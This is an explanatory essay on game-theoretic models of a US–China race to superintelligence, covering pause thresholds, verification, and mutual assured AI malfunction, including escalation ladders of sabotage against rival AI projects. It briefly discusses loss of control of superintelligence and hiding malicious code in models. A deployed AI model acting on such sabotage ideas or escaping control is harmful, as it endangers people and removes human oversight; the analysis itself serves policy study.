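Each state has two thresholds. The lower one is the value of C at which it will pause if its rival pauses:

C = [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

The upper one is the value at which it will pause even if its rival races:

C = [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the probability (0.85) that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, B is (1 − s)/σ, and P is the state's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice.

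For two evenly matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and P is 0.5, so the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The table shows what a state can expect at three values of C.

| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
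| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Preemption |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Safe harmony |

When C is 1, both states race, although both would do better if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this case preemption. In the case they call trust, C is 3 and each state will pause if it expects the other to. In the case they call safe harmony, C is 10 and catastrophe is so bad that each state pauses whatever the other does, because joining the race would only add to the danger.

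The remaining outcome, subversion, occurs only when the rivals are unequal. Suppose one state leads by 0.3 and C is 2. The leader has a 95% chance of winning if both pause and still has an 82% chance if only its rival races, so it pauses. The laggard can raise its chance from 5% to 18% by racing, so it races despite the danger. It would pause only if C rose above about 3.9. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. In this laboratory experiment, volunteers played a two-player race, and those who fell behind made less safe choices. Volunteers in a game are a poor guide to how governments behave, but national leaders who fear permanent subordination would presumably feel the pressure to take risks more strongly.

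The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If W were 0.7 instead of 1, they would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, because losing would be less disastrous. Doubling σ would lower them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners would be less sure of winning. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the lower threshold would rise to about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters of this size. The model's input should be the risk that racing adds, which these surveys do not isolate.

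C measures how much worse catastrophe is than a safe defeat. When W is 1, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −C. An official who thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction therefore has a C of 0, however frightening they find both. In this model, two evenly matched governments with that view will race.

But this result depends on the model's odd assumption that even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins, and half the time it is the rival. The pause therefore removes the danger of losing control but not of being dominated. A state that mainly wants to survive would gain more from an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. If it valued today's balance of power at 0.9, it would have little reason to cheat even with C at 0, because even a race it was sure to win would be worth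 only 0.85, given a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues may therefore underestimate how attractive a lasting moratorium would be to the officials who fear China most.

### The earlier race model

Roussel and colleagues build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to win. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 would face a 30% risk of disaster.

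Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. They leave out the possibility that disaster is worse than the worst defeat, which is equivalent to fixing C at 0. Their teams can be more or less reckless, but none would rather lose to a bitter enemy than risk catastrophe. The most important change Roussel and colleagues make is to allow for that preference.

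The older model remains useful because it shows how information can affect the risk of disaster. In one case, two teams are at maximum enmity, and capability is spread over a range twice as wide as the range of safety. If neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If everyone knows everything, it is 42%, because a leader that can see a rival close behind will sacrifice safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity reduces the 42% to 23%. Adding rivals usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk when nobody has any information rises from zero to 60%.

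Information about who is ahead can make a race more reckless, which seems to be bad news for arms control, because arms control depends on information. But the teams in the model behind this finding choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals see new capabilities only after a delay, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They also find that low risk leads only to racing, high risk leads only to restraint, and in between either can happen. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, although governments do not maximise profits. Information about whether a rival has stopped therefore makes an agreement possible,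 but an inspector who counts chips to get it also learns who is ahead, which can make the race more reckless.

### When the rival will build anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger catastrophe does not deter a race already under way. Both sides suffer just as much if the leader waits and its rival deploys an unsafe system as they do if the leader deploys one itself. The catastrophe therefore cancels out when the leader compares its options, leaving only the advantage of being first.

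Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 1 to deploy, and would cause a loss of 100 if it were unsafe. Deploying it makes sense on its own merits only if success is worth more than about 26, but a state that expects its rival to deploy will go ahead once success is worth more than 1.25. If the loss were 1,000, the first threshold would rise to about 251 and the second would stay at 1.25. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

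Tan's arithmetic is right, but the catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one side holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting doesn't make catastrophe less likely. An agreement is meant to make that assumption false. Abraham and colleagues also find that waiting doesn't help when a rival has already chosen to accelerate, since both countries then suffer the harm whatever the second one does. Tan has described the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma, which is a reason to doubt that fear alone will stop a race.

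Tan also shows how fear can speed up a race. If a government believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, a worse potential catastrophe gives it more reason to build first. Suppose the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. A government that puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70% then gains an extra 10 points from racing, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". An American official who hears that superintelligence could kill everyone may conclude that the United States should build it before China does, because China would be less careful.

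Tan proposes to close this region by making unsafe deployment more costly and the prize for winning smaller. Developers would have to deposit a large sum before deploying a system, and would forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification. Tan concedes that a state might still forfeit the deposit to gain total dominance, and therefore also wants the winner to share the benefits. If the winner had to give half of them to the loser, nobody would gain by being first. States could promise this in a treaty, but the loser would have to trust a state with a decisive military advantage to honour it.

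### Checking that the other side has stopped

In a trust dilemma, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping its word, so verification only has to reassure each state that the other has stopped. To explain why this is difficult, Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to help an enemy. The problem is worst when a technology is used throughout the economy and inspectors cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. AI in general has both features. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would have neither, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep these separate from the computers their armed forces rely on. They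 admit that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

Better algorithms can increase capabilities without new data centres, so an agreement might also have to cover research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check compliance. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the field, so inspectors could monitor both the computing power and the people. But AI systems will probably do more of the research, and a government can hide these systems more easily than a team of famous scientists.

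Even good verification may weaken with time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long each side would have to respond if the other secretly resumed work. In one example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, that falls to 5.7 months after two years, because a cheat could do the same research on far more chips. A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring, and eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after 18.9 months in this example. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

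These dates are illustrative, and Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. But the underlying problem does not depend on the exact numbers. If both sides can keep building data centres during a pause, cheating gets quicker every month, which is a reason to limit new computing power too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, which is longer than any of Gan's estimates.

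Most of these models also assume a contest between two countries, each acting as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president facing an election may not choose what is best for the country over 20 years. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could compete with the leading American and Chinese companies, but a pause between two governments would give other projects time to catch up.

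### What a briefing would have to change

Governments act on how bad they believe losing control would be, whether or not they are right. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence doesn't measure how bad officials think losing control would be compared with losing the race. An official can support a safety institute and still think a Chinese victory would be just as bad as an uncontrolled superintelligence.

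Persuading that official that superintelligence is dangerous may therefore not be enough. The official would also have to believe that losing control is considerably worse than losing to China, or that an agreement could prevent both. The briefing would have to challenge any belief that an American system would be much safer than a Chinese one, since an official who believes that and fears superintelligence has a reason to hurry.

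The more an official fears superintelligence, the less trust in China they may need to support a pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with evenly matched states and the assumptions used in the table, an official who puts C at 2 should support a pause only if at least 79% confident that China will pause too. That threshold falls to 48% at a C of 3 and 20% at a C of 5. A briefing could therefore bring an official closer to restraint by making the danger more vivid or by showing how inspectors would catch cheating. Chinese officials would have to reason the same way, because an American official has little reason to expect restraint from a government that sees no danger.

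If a briefing describes the danger in detail but presents China as certain to race, the official who reads it will have no confidence that China would hold back. On the same assumptions, that official should still race unless they think losing control would be nearly nine times as bad as winning would be good.

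## How is mutual assured AI malfunction supposed to deter a race?

The United States and China have little reason to trust each other to stop building superintelligence. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each would hold back anyway because it expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt to get ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

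The idea of threatening force against AI projects predates MAIM. In 2023, as *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the paper, called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted states to agree on a moratorium before enforcing it, whereas under MAIM states threaten each other's projects out of self-interest, before any treaty exists.

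### The argument step by step

The argument is that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they don't have to work out which will happen before trying to stop the project.

The rival can also disrupt the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would slow the project down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the proposal also assumes that sabotage, or the threat of it, would protect a state more cheaply and reliably than investing hugely in racing.

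Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means threatening to make a state's attempt fail. If the state's leaders expect sabotage to ruin their project, they have little reason to pay for it. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens some further harm that would leave the state worse off even if its attempt succeeded.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows how such a threat could take the place of trust. In that game a state scores 12 if it races alone, 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back, so both race. Suppose that a state that holds back can sabotage a rival that doesn't, that the sabotage works half the time, and that a ruined project leaves both sides with 5. Racing alone is then worth 8.5 on average, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. Holding back alone is worth 2.5, more than the 1 from a mutual race.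 Whatever the other state does, each now does better by holding back. With these invented numbers, the sabotage would have to work only about 29% of the time for that to be true.

The result depends on sabotage not starting a war. If successful sabotage led to a war that both sides scored at −20, a state that had fallen behind would do better to submit, which it scores at 0, than to carry out its threat. The builder would know this and ignore the threat. Much of the proposal is therefore about keeping sabotage limited and making its purpose easy to understand.

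### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures. The lowest rung is espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building. The next is covert sabotage, which makes the work go wrong without revealing that anyone has attacked it. Overt cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply come third, followed by physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

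Starting on a low rung gives the builder a chance to back down, and MIRI notes that it also lets the other side find out whether milder measures are enough. It also shows resolve, because a government that has already risked a cyberattack is easier to believe when it threatens something worse. The highest rung, an attack on unrelated targets, relies on punishment, since it would hurt the builder without stopping its AI project. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, extends the ladder as far as nuclear detonations, but thinks that states become much less likely to act as the measures become more severe.

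A state also has to decide when to start escalating. The proposal's clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. They consider it the most plausible path to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control of AI.

Other dangerous capabilities would not necessarily provoke sabotage. In a podcast interview for the legal publication Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks expected superpowers to worry about an AI with expert knowledge of viruses mainly because terrorists might use it. That shared threat gives the superpowers a reason to cooperate. An AI that could find nuclear submarines or design an effective missile shield would threaten a superpower's nuclear deterrent,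 so that superpower might sabotage the AI.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a standoff of this kind will arise by default but that states would have to maintain it deliberately. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country with strong defences might have been tempted to strike first, so each side agreed to stay vulnerable. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to bury or fortify their largest data centres. Even a rumour of such a project could persuade a rival that it had to act soon.

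They also want each government to make clear what it would do at each rung of the ladder, because a state that discovers an intruder in its power grid might otherwise think that a general war has begun. They think better cyberweapons would help, because a state that can disable a project remotely has less need for missiles. And they want governments to build data centres far from cities. Cold War strategists came to favour aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities, a policy known as city avoidance. Hendrycks told Lawfare that disabling a power plant would be much more provocative if it also supplied a city.

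States must also be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats this as a central difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check what a data centre was doing without revealing its owner's secrets. They expect the threat of sabotage to help governments obtain inspections, because a state can show that its work is harmless by letting inspectors in.

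"Superintelligence Strategy" gives security officials the unusual advice to put protecting AI systems from terrorists ahead of protecting them from superpowers. Hendrycks thinks protection against a superpower would take many years, weaken American companies and make the standoff less stable. He compares leaving systems open to rivals in this way to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed others to inspect them. An American agency that followed his advice would knowingly leave China able to spy on, and perhaps disable, some of America's most valuable technology.

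The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the larger strategy as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and other groups that might not care about retaliation. Governments would track advanced chips, protect the files that contain trained models and require safeguards against misuse. These measures also protect the deterrent, which works only if the people who could build a dangerous system have something to lose.

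Competitiveness means making more chips at home, using AI in the armed forces and limiting disruption from automation. It includes reducing American dependence on chips from Taiwan, which Hendrycks thinks has at least a 20% chance of being invaded this decade. The United States and China would still compete over drones, robots and chips, which makes the strategy easier for an American official to accept than a general pause. But chips bought for commerce can also train a superintelligence, so the more both countries invest in them, the more closely each has to watch how the other uses them.

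### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. The two forms of deterrence differ in several ways, and Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel a teaching aid and say their argument doesn't depend on it.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
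|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The attacker's cities and people | The rival's AI project |
| When it would carry out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes a superintelligence |
| What crosses the line | A nuclear attack | Fully autonomous AI research, or another bid for dominance |
| What it needs | Weapons that can survive a first strike | Early detection, and a project that remains vulnerable |
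| What counts as success | No nuclear war | Several years without a bid for dominance, while states build something more durable |

Tan shows why the timing has to be different. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike makes sense only if disarming the enemy is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the strike, π is the chance that it destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, and D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 50%, the threshold is 102. If D rises to 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,002, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. Making the arsenal harder to destroy has a similar effect. With D back at 100, cutting π to 10% raises the threshold to 910.

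Tan argues that this protection disappears in a race to AGI. Once one state controls a system that can dominate every other country, nobody can retaliate. A government that waited for the equivalent of a nuclear attack would therefore respond too late. Under MAIM, states would respond earlier, while the project is still vulnerable.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this makes it a form of preemption, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who was responsible, because the builder only has to expect that somebody will sabotage the project. Nuclear deterrence fails once anyone fires a missile, but states might carry out small acts of sabotage for years while the larger standoff held.

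Crossing the line is also much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because companies can automate AI research one task at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, the United States has never said exactly how severe a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. However, that example concerns attacks, and a government automating its own laboratories may not realise that others see it as an aggressor.

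### What loss of control adds

To see how much the danger of losing control matters, suppose a rival rates the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence at 100 and the harm from domination by the builder at 30. If the builder has a 10% chance of losing control, the expected harm to the rival is 37. If the builder is certain to keep control, the expected harm is 30, and sabotage that reliably stopped the project would still be worthwhile if its own expected harm to the rival were below 30. If the rival thinks domination is just as bad as losing control, the expected harm is 100 in both cases.

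MAIM could therefore arise even if control were certain, as long as superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. One commenter called this a selling point in response to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post introducing the paper on the forum LessWrong. Governments would only have to believe that somebody could build a superintelligence, not that controlling one is difficult. So an official can accept the whole case for MAIM and still think that uncontrolled AI is science fiction.

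The danger of losing control matters more for the builder's allies. Britain might expect an American superintelligence to leave it free and prosperous, and so assign American domination a harm of 0. With a 10% chance of losing control, the project would still have an expected harm of 10 for Britain. If control were certain, the expected harm would be 0 and Britain would have no reason to object. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned about an intelligence recursion, but that concern depends on the risk that the builder will lose control.

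It also limits what promises can achieve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to prevent an attack by showing that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. For example, it might restrict its own future actions or make sacrifices that only a peaceful state would accept. Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments. If China believed that the rule would hold, it would have less reason to fear an American superintelligence that worked as intended. But an American promise would not bind a system that the United States could not control.

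The danger of losing control may also make a decision to stop easier for the builder's leaders to defend at home. A president who gave in to Chinese sabotage would look weak, but Delaney points out that the United States could say it stopped because of its own safety worries. If everyone knew that control was certain, the United States could not give that explanation, and any negotiation would be about who got the power and how to share it.

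### From detection to a decision

This scenario uses Delaney's assumption that the United States leads and China tries to stop it. The timeline is invented. An American company, with government support, sets thousands of AI systems to work designing their successors. Its engineers expect to have a superintelligence in 12 months. Chinese intelligence takes two months to discover the project, and China's leaders take another two to decide that it is more than ordinary AI-assisted research, which leaves them eight months to stop it.

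Beijing first warns Washington privately that it regards fully autonomous AI research as a threat to its survival, and offers to accept inspections if Washington does the same. Washington refuses. American officials think this is another of the many "final warnings" that China has issued without following up. Beijing then covertly sabotages the American project, setting it back three months. When the Americans discover the cause, they have to take the warning seriously.

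The United States could move its AI work to hardened or scattered sites, but this would take time and confirm China's fears. It could retaliate, and China would then have to decide whether to escalate or give up. It could also negotiate. Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down, because its public cares much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. An agreement that left both countries secure would also achieve most of what Washington wants.

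China would have to stop as well, because Washington would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. A settlement might therefore ban autonomous AI research in both countries and let each inspect the other's data centres. Each would also keep the means to disable them, so neither would have to rely on the other's word.

This outcome is possible only if the rival has enough time to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond permitted capabilities its "breakout time", and argues that rivals must be able to detect and respond faster than that. If the American project had needed only three months, it would have finished the superintelligence while Beijing was still debating what it had found. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months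 to years.

The roles could also be reversed. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed published alongside the paper, describes a scenario in which Beijing is on the verge of superintelligence and Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Americans who find that threat reasonable have reason to expect the same from China.

Even a successful settlement would leave open what to do about superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI development but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues say that if humanity eventually attempts an intelligence recursion, it should do so with careful preparation and oversight, free from competitive pressure. Hendrycks told Lawfare that states might accept a project if several of them ran it together or clearly shared the benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that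 a joint project could still lose control of its system, so the years gained through deterrence help only if researchers use them to make control more likely.

### Prediction, policy or persuasion

Some people use "MAIM" to mean a prediction of how governments will behave once they understand superintelligence. Delaney calls this "descriptive MAIM" and divides it into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Each step is more likely than not if the one before it happens, but multiplying the figures gives only about a 25% chance of all three. The figures are one researcher's judgement.

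Hendrycks told Lawfare in March 2025 that mutual assured AI malfunction described where the world might be later, and that he did not think Chinese officials were considering the idea yet. The *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* post said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while Hendrycks and colleagues' revised paper, published in April, says that states may threaten to do so. If governments regularly have to destroy each other's projects, they are preventing superintelligence by force because the threat has failed to deter them.

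MAIM can also be a policy, which Delaney calls "normative MAIM". The TIME op-ed says that the United States must make clear that it will retaliate against a rival's destabilising project, and that it should expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the paper as "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues say in their answers to common questions that they are not advocating attacks. The two positions are compatible if the threat is meant to deter rivals without being carried out, but a government adopting the policy would still have to be willing to carry it out.

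MAIM's policy of preserving vulnerability could be wrong even if its prediction of sabotage is right. If China would sabotage an American project, and a nuclear war might follow, Washington could reasonably try to make sabotage harder instead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a national AI deterrence strategy to stop other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, including commitments to respond with measures such as sanctions. MAIM requires the United States to remain exposed to sabotage, whereas this strategy would punish countries that attempted it. Because both are called deterrence, an official could easily support both without noticing that they conflict.

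MAIM is also a way to persuade officials. Hendrycks said in his Lawfare interview that he had been in Washington the week before to discuss the paper. He said the main task was "socializing" the idea, so that it would be familiar and ready to use when leaders became alarmed about AI. A reader of the LessWrong post praised the paper for explaining the danger in terms security officials could understand, but objected that it presented what its writers wanted as inevitable. The reader suspected they were attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy.

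Deterrence does depend partly on such prophecies, because a threat works only if the other side expects it to be carried out. If American and Chinese officials both come to believe that a bid for superintelligence will provoke sabotage, each has less reason to attempt one. Delaney lists making China more aware of the danger among the steps that supporters of MAIM might take. But an official who is briefed to expect sabotage could conclude only that rivals are dangerous, not that racing is self-defeating, and respond by hardening the data centres and speeding up the project.

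## Would deterrence by sabotage be stable?

MAIM can restrain a race only if the leading state expects its rivals to notice a bid for superintelligence and stop it, with consequences they are willing to accept. David Abecassis of MIRI uses general deterrence theory to break this down into seven conditions. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing a red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rivals need the means and the will to carry out their threat. The harm they threaten must outweigh what the builder hopes to gain, and the builder must weigh harms against gains when it decides what to do.

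Abecassis's example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan. An invasion would be obvious, but a bid for superintelligence might look like a company improving its products. He concludes that MAIM fails several of the conditions. In April 2025, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written by Wildeford and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reached a similar view, as did a separate commentary by three RAND analysts. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all of them that September.

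### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that intelligence agencies could raise a false alarm, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and American analysts mistook this for a sprint to superintelligence. They could also miss a real danger, such as a new model design that lets a rival leap ahead. Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres, and too little on watching algorithms and better use of data, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

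False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because most large data centres are harmless. Suppose one of 50 sites is being used in a bid for superintelligence. Analysts spot a dangerous site 90% of the time, but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. They would flag about six sites, each with about a 16% chance of being the dangerous one. A government that thought domination ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack would still have reason to attack all six.

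Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM includes inspections and talks that would improve visibility. The first point is only partly convincing. Governments could misread each other without MAIM, but a government that has prepared to sabotage its rivals can act on a misreading faster.

Abecassis calls the second point circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and would need the threat to obtain inspections. A government could avoid this problem by demanding access to every data centre above a certain size and treating a refusal as a warning sign. But it would then have to be willing to sabotage a site that might be harmless, which makes the threat harder to believe.

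### Faster research on fewer chips

Better algorithms make detection harder by reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Suppose a project needs 100,000 chips today, and that number falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, about 3,700 chips would be enough, and many more buildings could hold them. If the number of suspect sites rose from 50 to 500, the analysts in the earlier example would flag about 51 of them, and each flagged site would have less than a 2% chance of being the dangerous one.

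This matters less for a contest between two governments than for preventing a loss of control. A state with 100,000 chips can use the better algorithms too, so its largest data centres would probably still run its most capable AI, and a rival could target those. But a small project with no hope of winning a race might still build something its owners could not control. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states could agree to keep their computing power in a few large centres even when the technology no longer required it.

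Automated research also leaves less time to respond and gives fewer outward signs. A company could move chips from writing customers' software to designing its next AI without changing anything a satellite could see. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis thinks that AI systems improving their successors could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. A government would have to confirm what it had found, choose a response and carry it out in that time.

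Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years. If it proves faster, they say, inspections would let states enforce earlier red lines. But nobody will know how fast the process is until somebody tries it, so states would have to agree on the earlier lines in advance.

### Where to draw the red line

A builder could also avoid provoking an attack by moving in small steps, none alarming enough to justify one. Strategists call this salami slicing. In Delaney's example, the United States gradually adds computing capacity and increases the size of its training runs, so that China never sees a sudden change.

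Abecassis adds that AI abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research, and its developers cannot predict by how much. They can also make it more capable after training, for instance by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance abilities that even the developers did not foresee.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by pointing out that laws often use words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks. If the talks failed, a first act of sabotage would show the builder that it had gone too far. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft. NATO countries have not said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably intrude more often if it were sure they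 would never fire.

These examples show that a vague line can deter, but they work partly because of conditions that are missing for AI. A pilot knows whose airspace the plane is in. People who disagree about what "reasonable" means can go to court, but no court could settle such a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. The table compares this with two later lines.

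| Possible red line | What a rival could observe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips, or gathering them in large data centres | Factories, buildings and power supplies | It would hold back useful AI as well |
| Developing an AI that could automate AI research | Perhaps the training run, but not what the model will be able to do | Even developers cannot predict a model's abilities |
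| Running fully autonomous AI research | Little, without spies or inspectors | It might leave too little time to respond |

The early line is the easiest to enforce, but states would be least willing to accept it because it would restrict much of the ordinary competition that MAIM would allow.

### How long sabotage would last

Developers keep copies of their work. Abecassis points out that they also watch a model closely during training, so they could probably return to an earlier version if a saboteur corrupted it. Destroying hardware is difficult too. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If a similar weapon destroyed 11% of a project's chips, computing that would have taken 12 months would take about 13 and a half. Wildeford and Delaney add that the builder could replace a ruined data centre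 or move training elsewhere.

Some methods would be harder to recover from. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work, and copying the files would not help, because any malicious code would be copied too. Delaney's list also includes killing leading researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid and could set AI back by years. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes quieter methods, such as disrupting supply chains or running information campaigns that inflame local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need.

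A rival could also steal the model. The reader who defended MAIM counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would make domination less likely, but it would also leave two governments holding a system that either might fail to control.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to gain several years. A 12-month project would take 16 months if sabotage wasted a quarter of its working time, and four years if it wasted three quarters. Only the second delay would be as long as they want, and attacks that damaging are the most likely to start a war.

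### Whether the threat would deter the leader

In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object mainly that the threat isn't credible. Mazarr's summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are far easier to disrupt. An attacker also might not need to hit hundreds of targets if the leading project used only a handful of sites.

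Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a credible threat of sabotage might not be enough. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may have little to lose by carrying on.

How reliable sabotage must be to deter a racer depends heavily on the value of racing alone. In the payoffs used earlier to explain MAIM, racing alone was worth 12, and sabotage had to work only about 29% of the time. If racing alone were worth 100, sabotage would have to work about 95% of the time, which few generals could promise.

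Fear of losing control would make racing less attractive to the builder. Suppose it saw a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence and rated that outcome at −700. Racing alone would then be worth 20 on average, and sabotage would have to work only about 67% of the time to deter the builder. The threat of sabotage therefore works best on a government that already doubts it could control what it is building.

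Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to race. It could steer that state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn how hostile it was. These benefits would be real, but they would come after deterrence had already failed. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue despite such a response.

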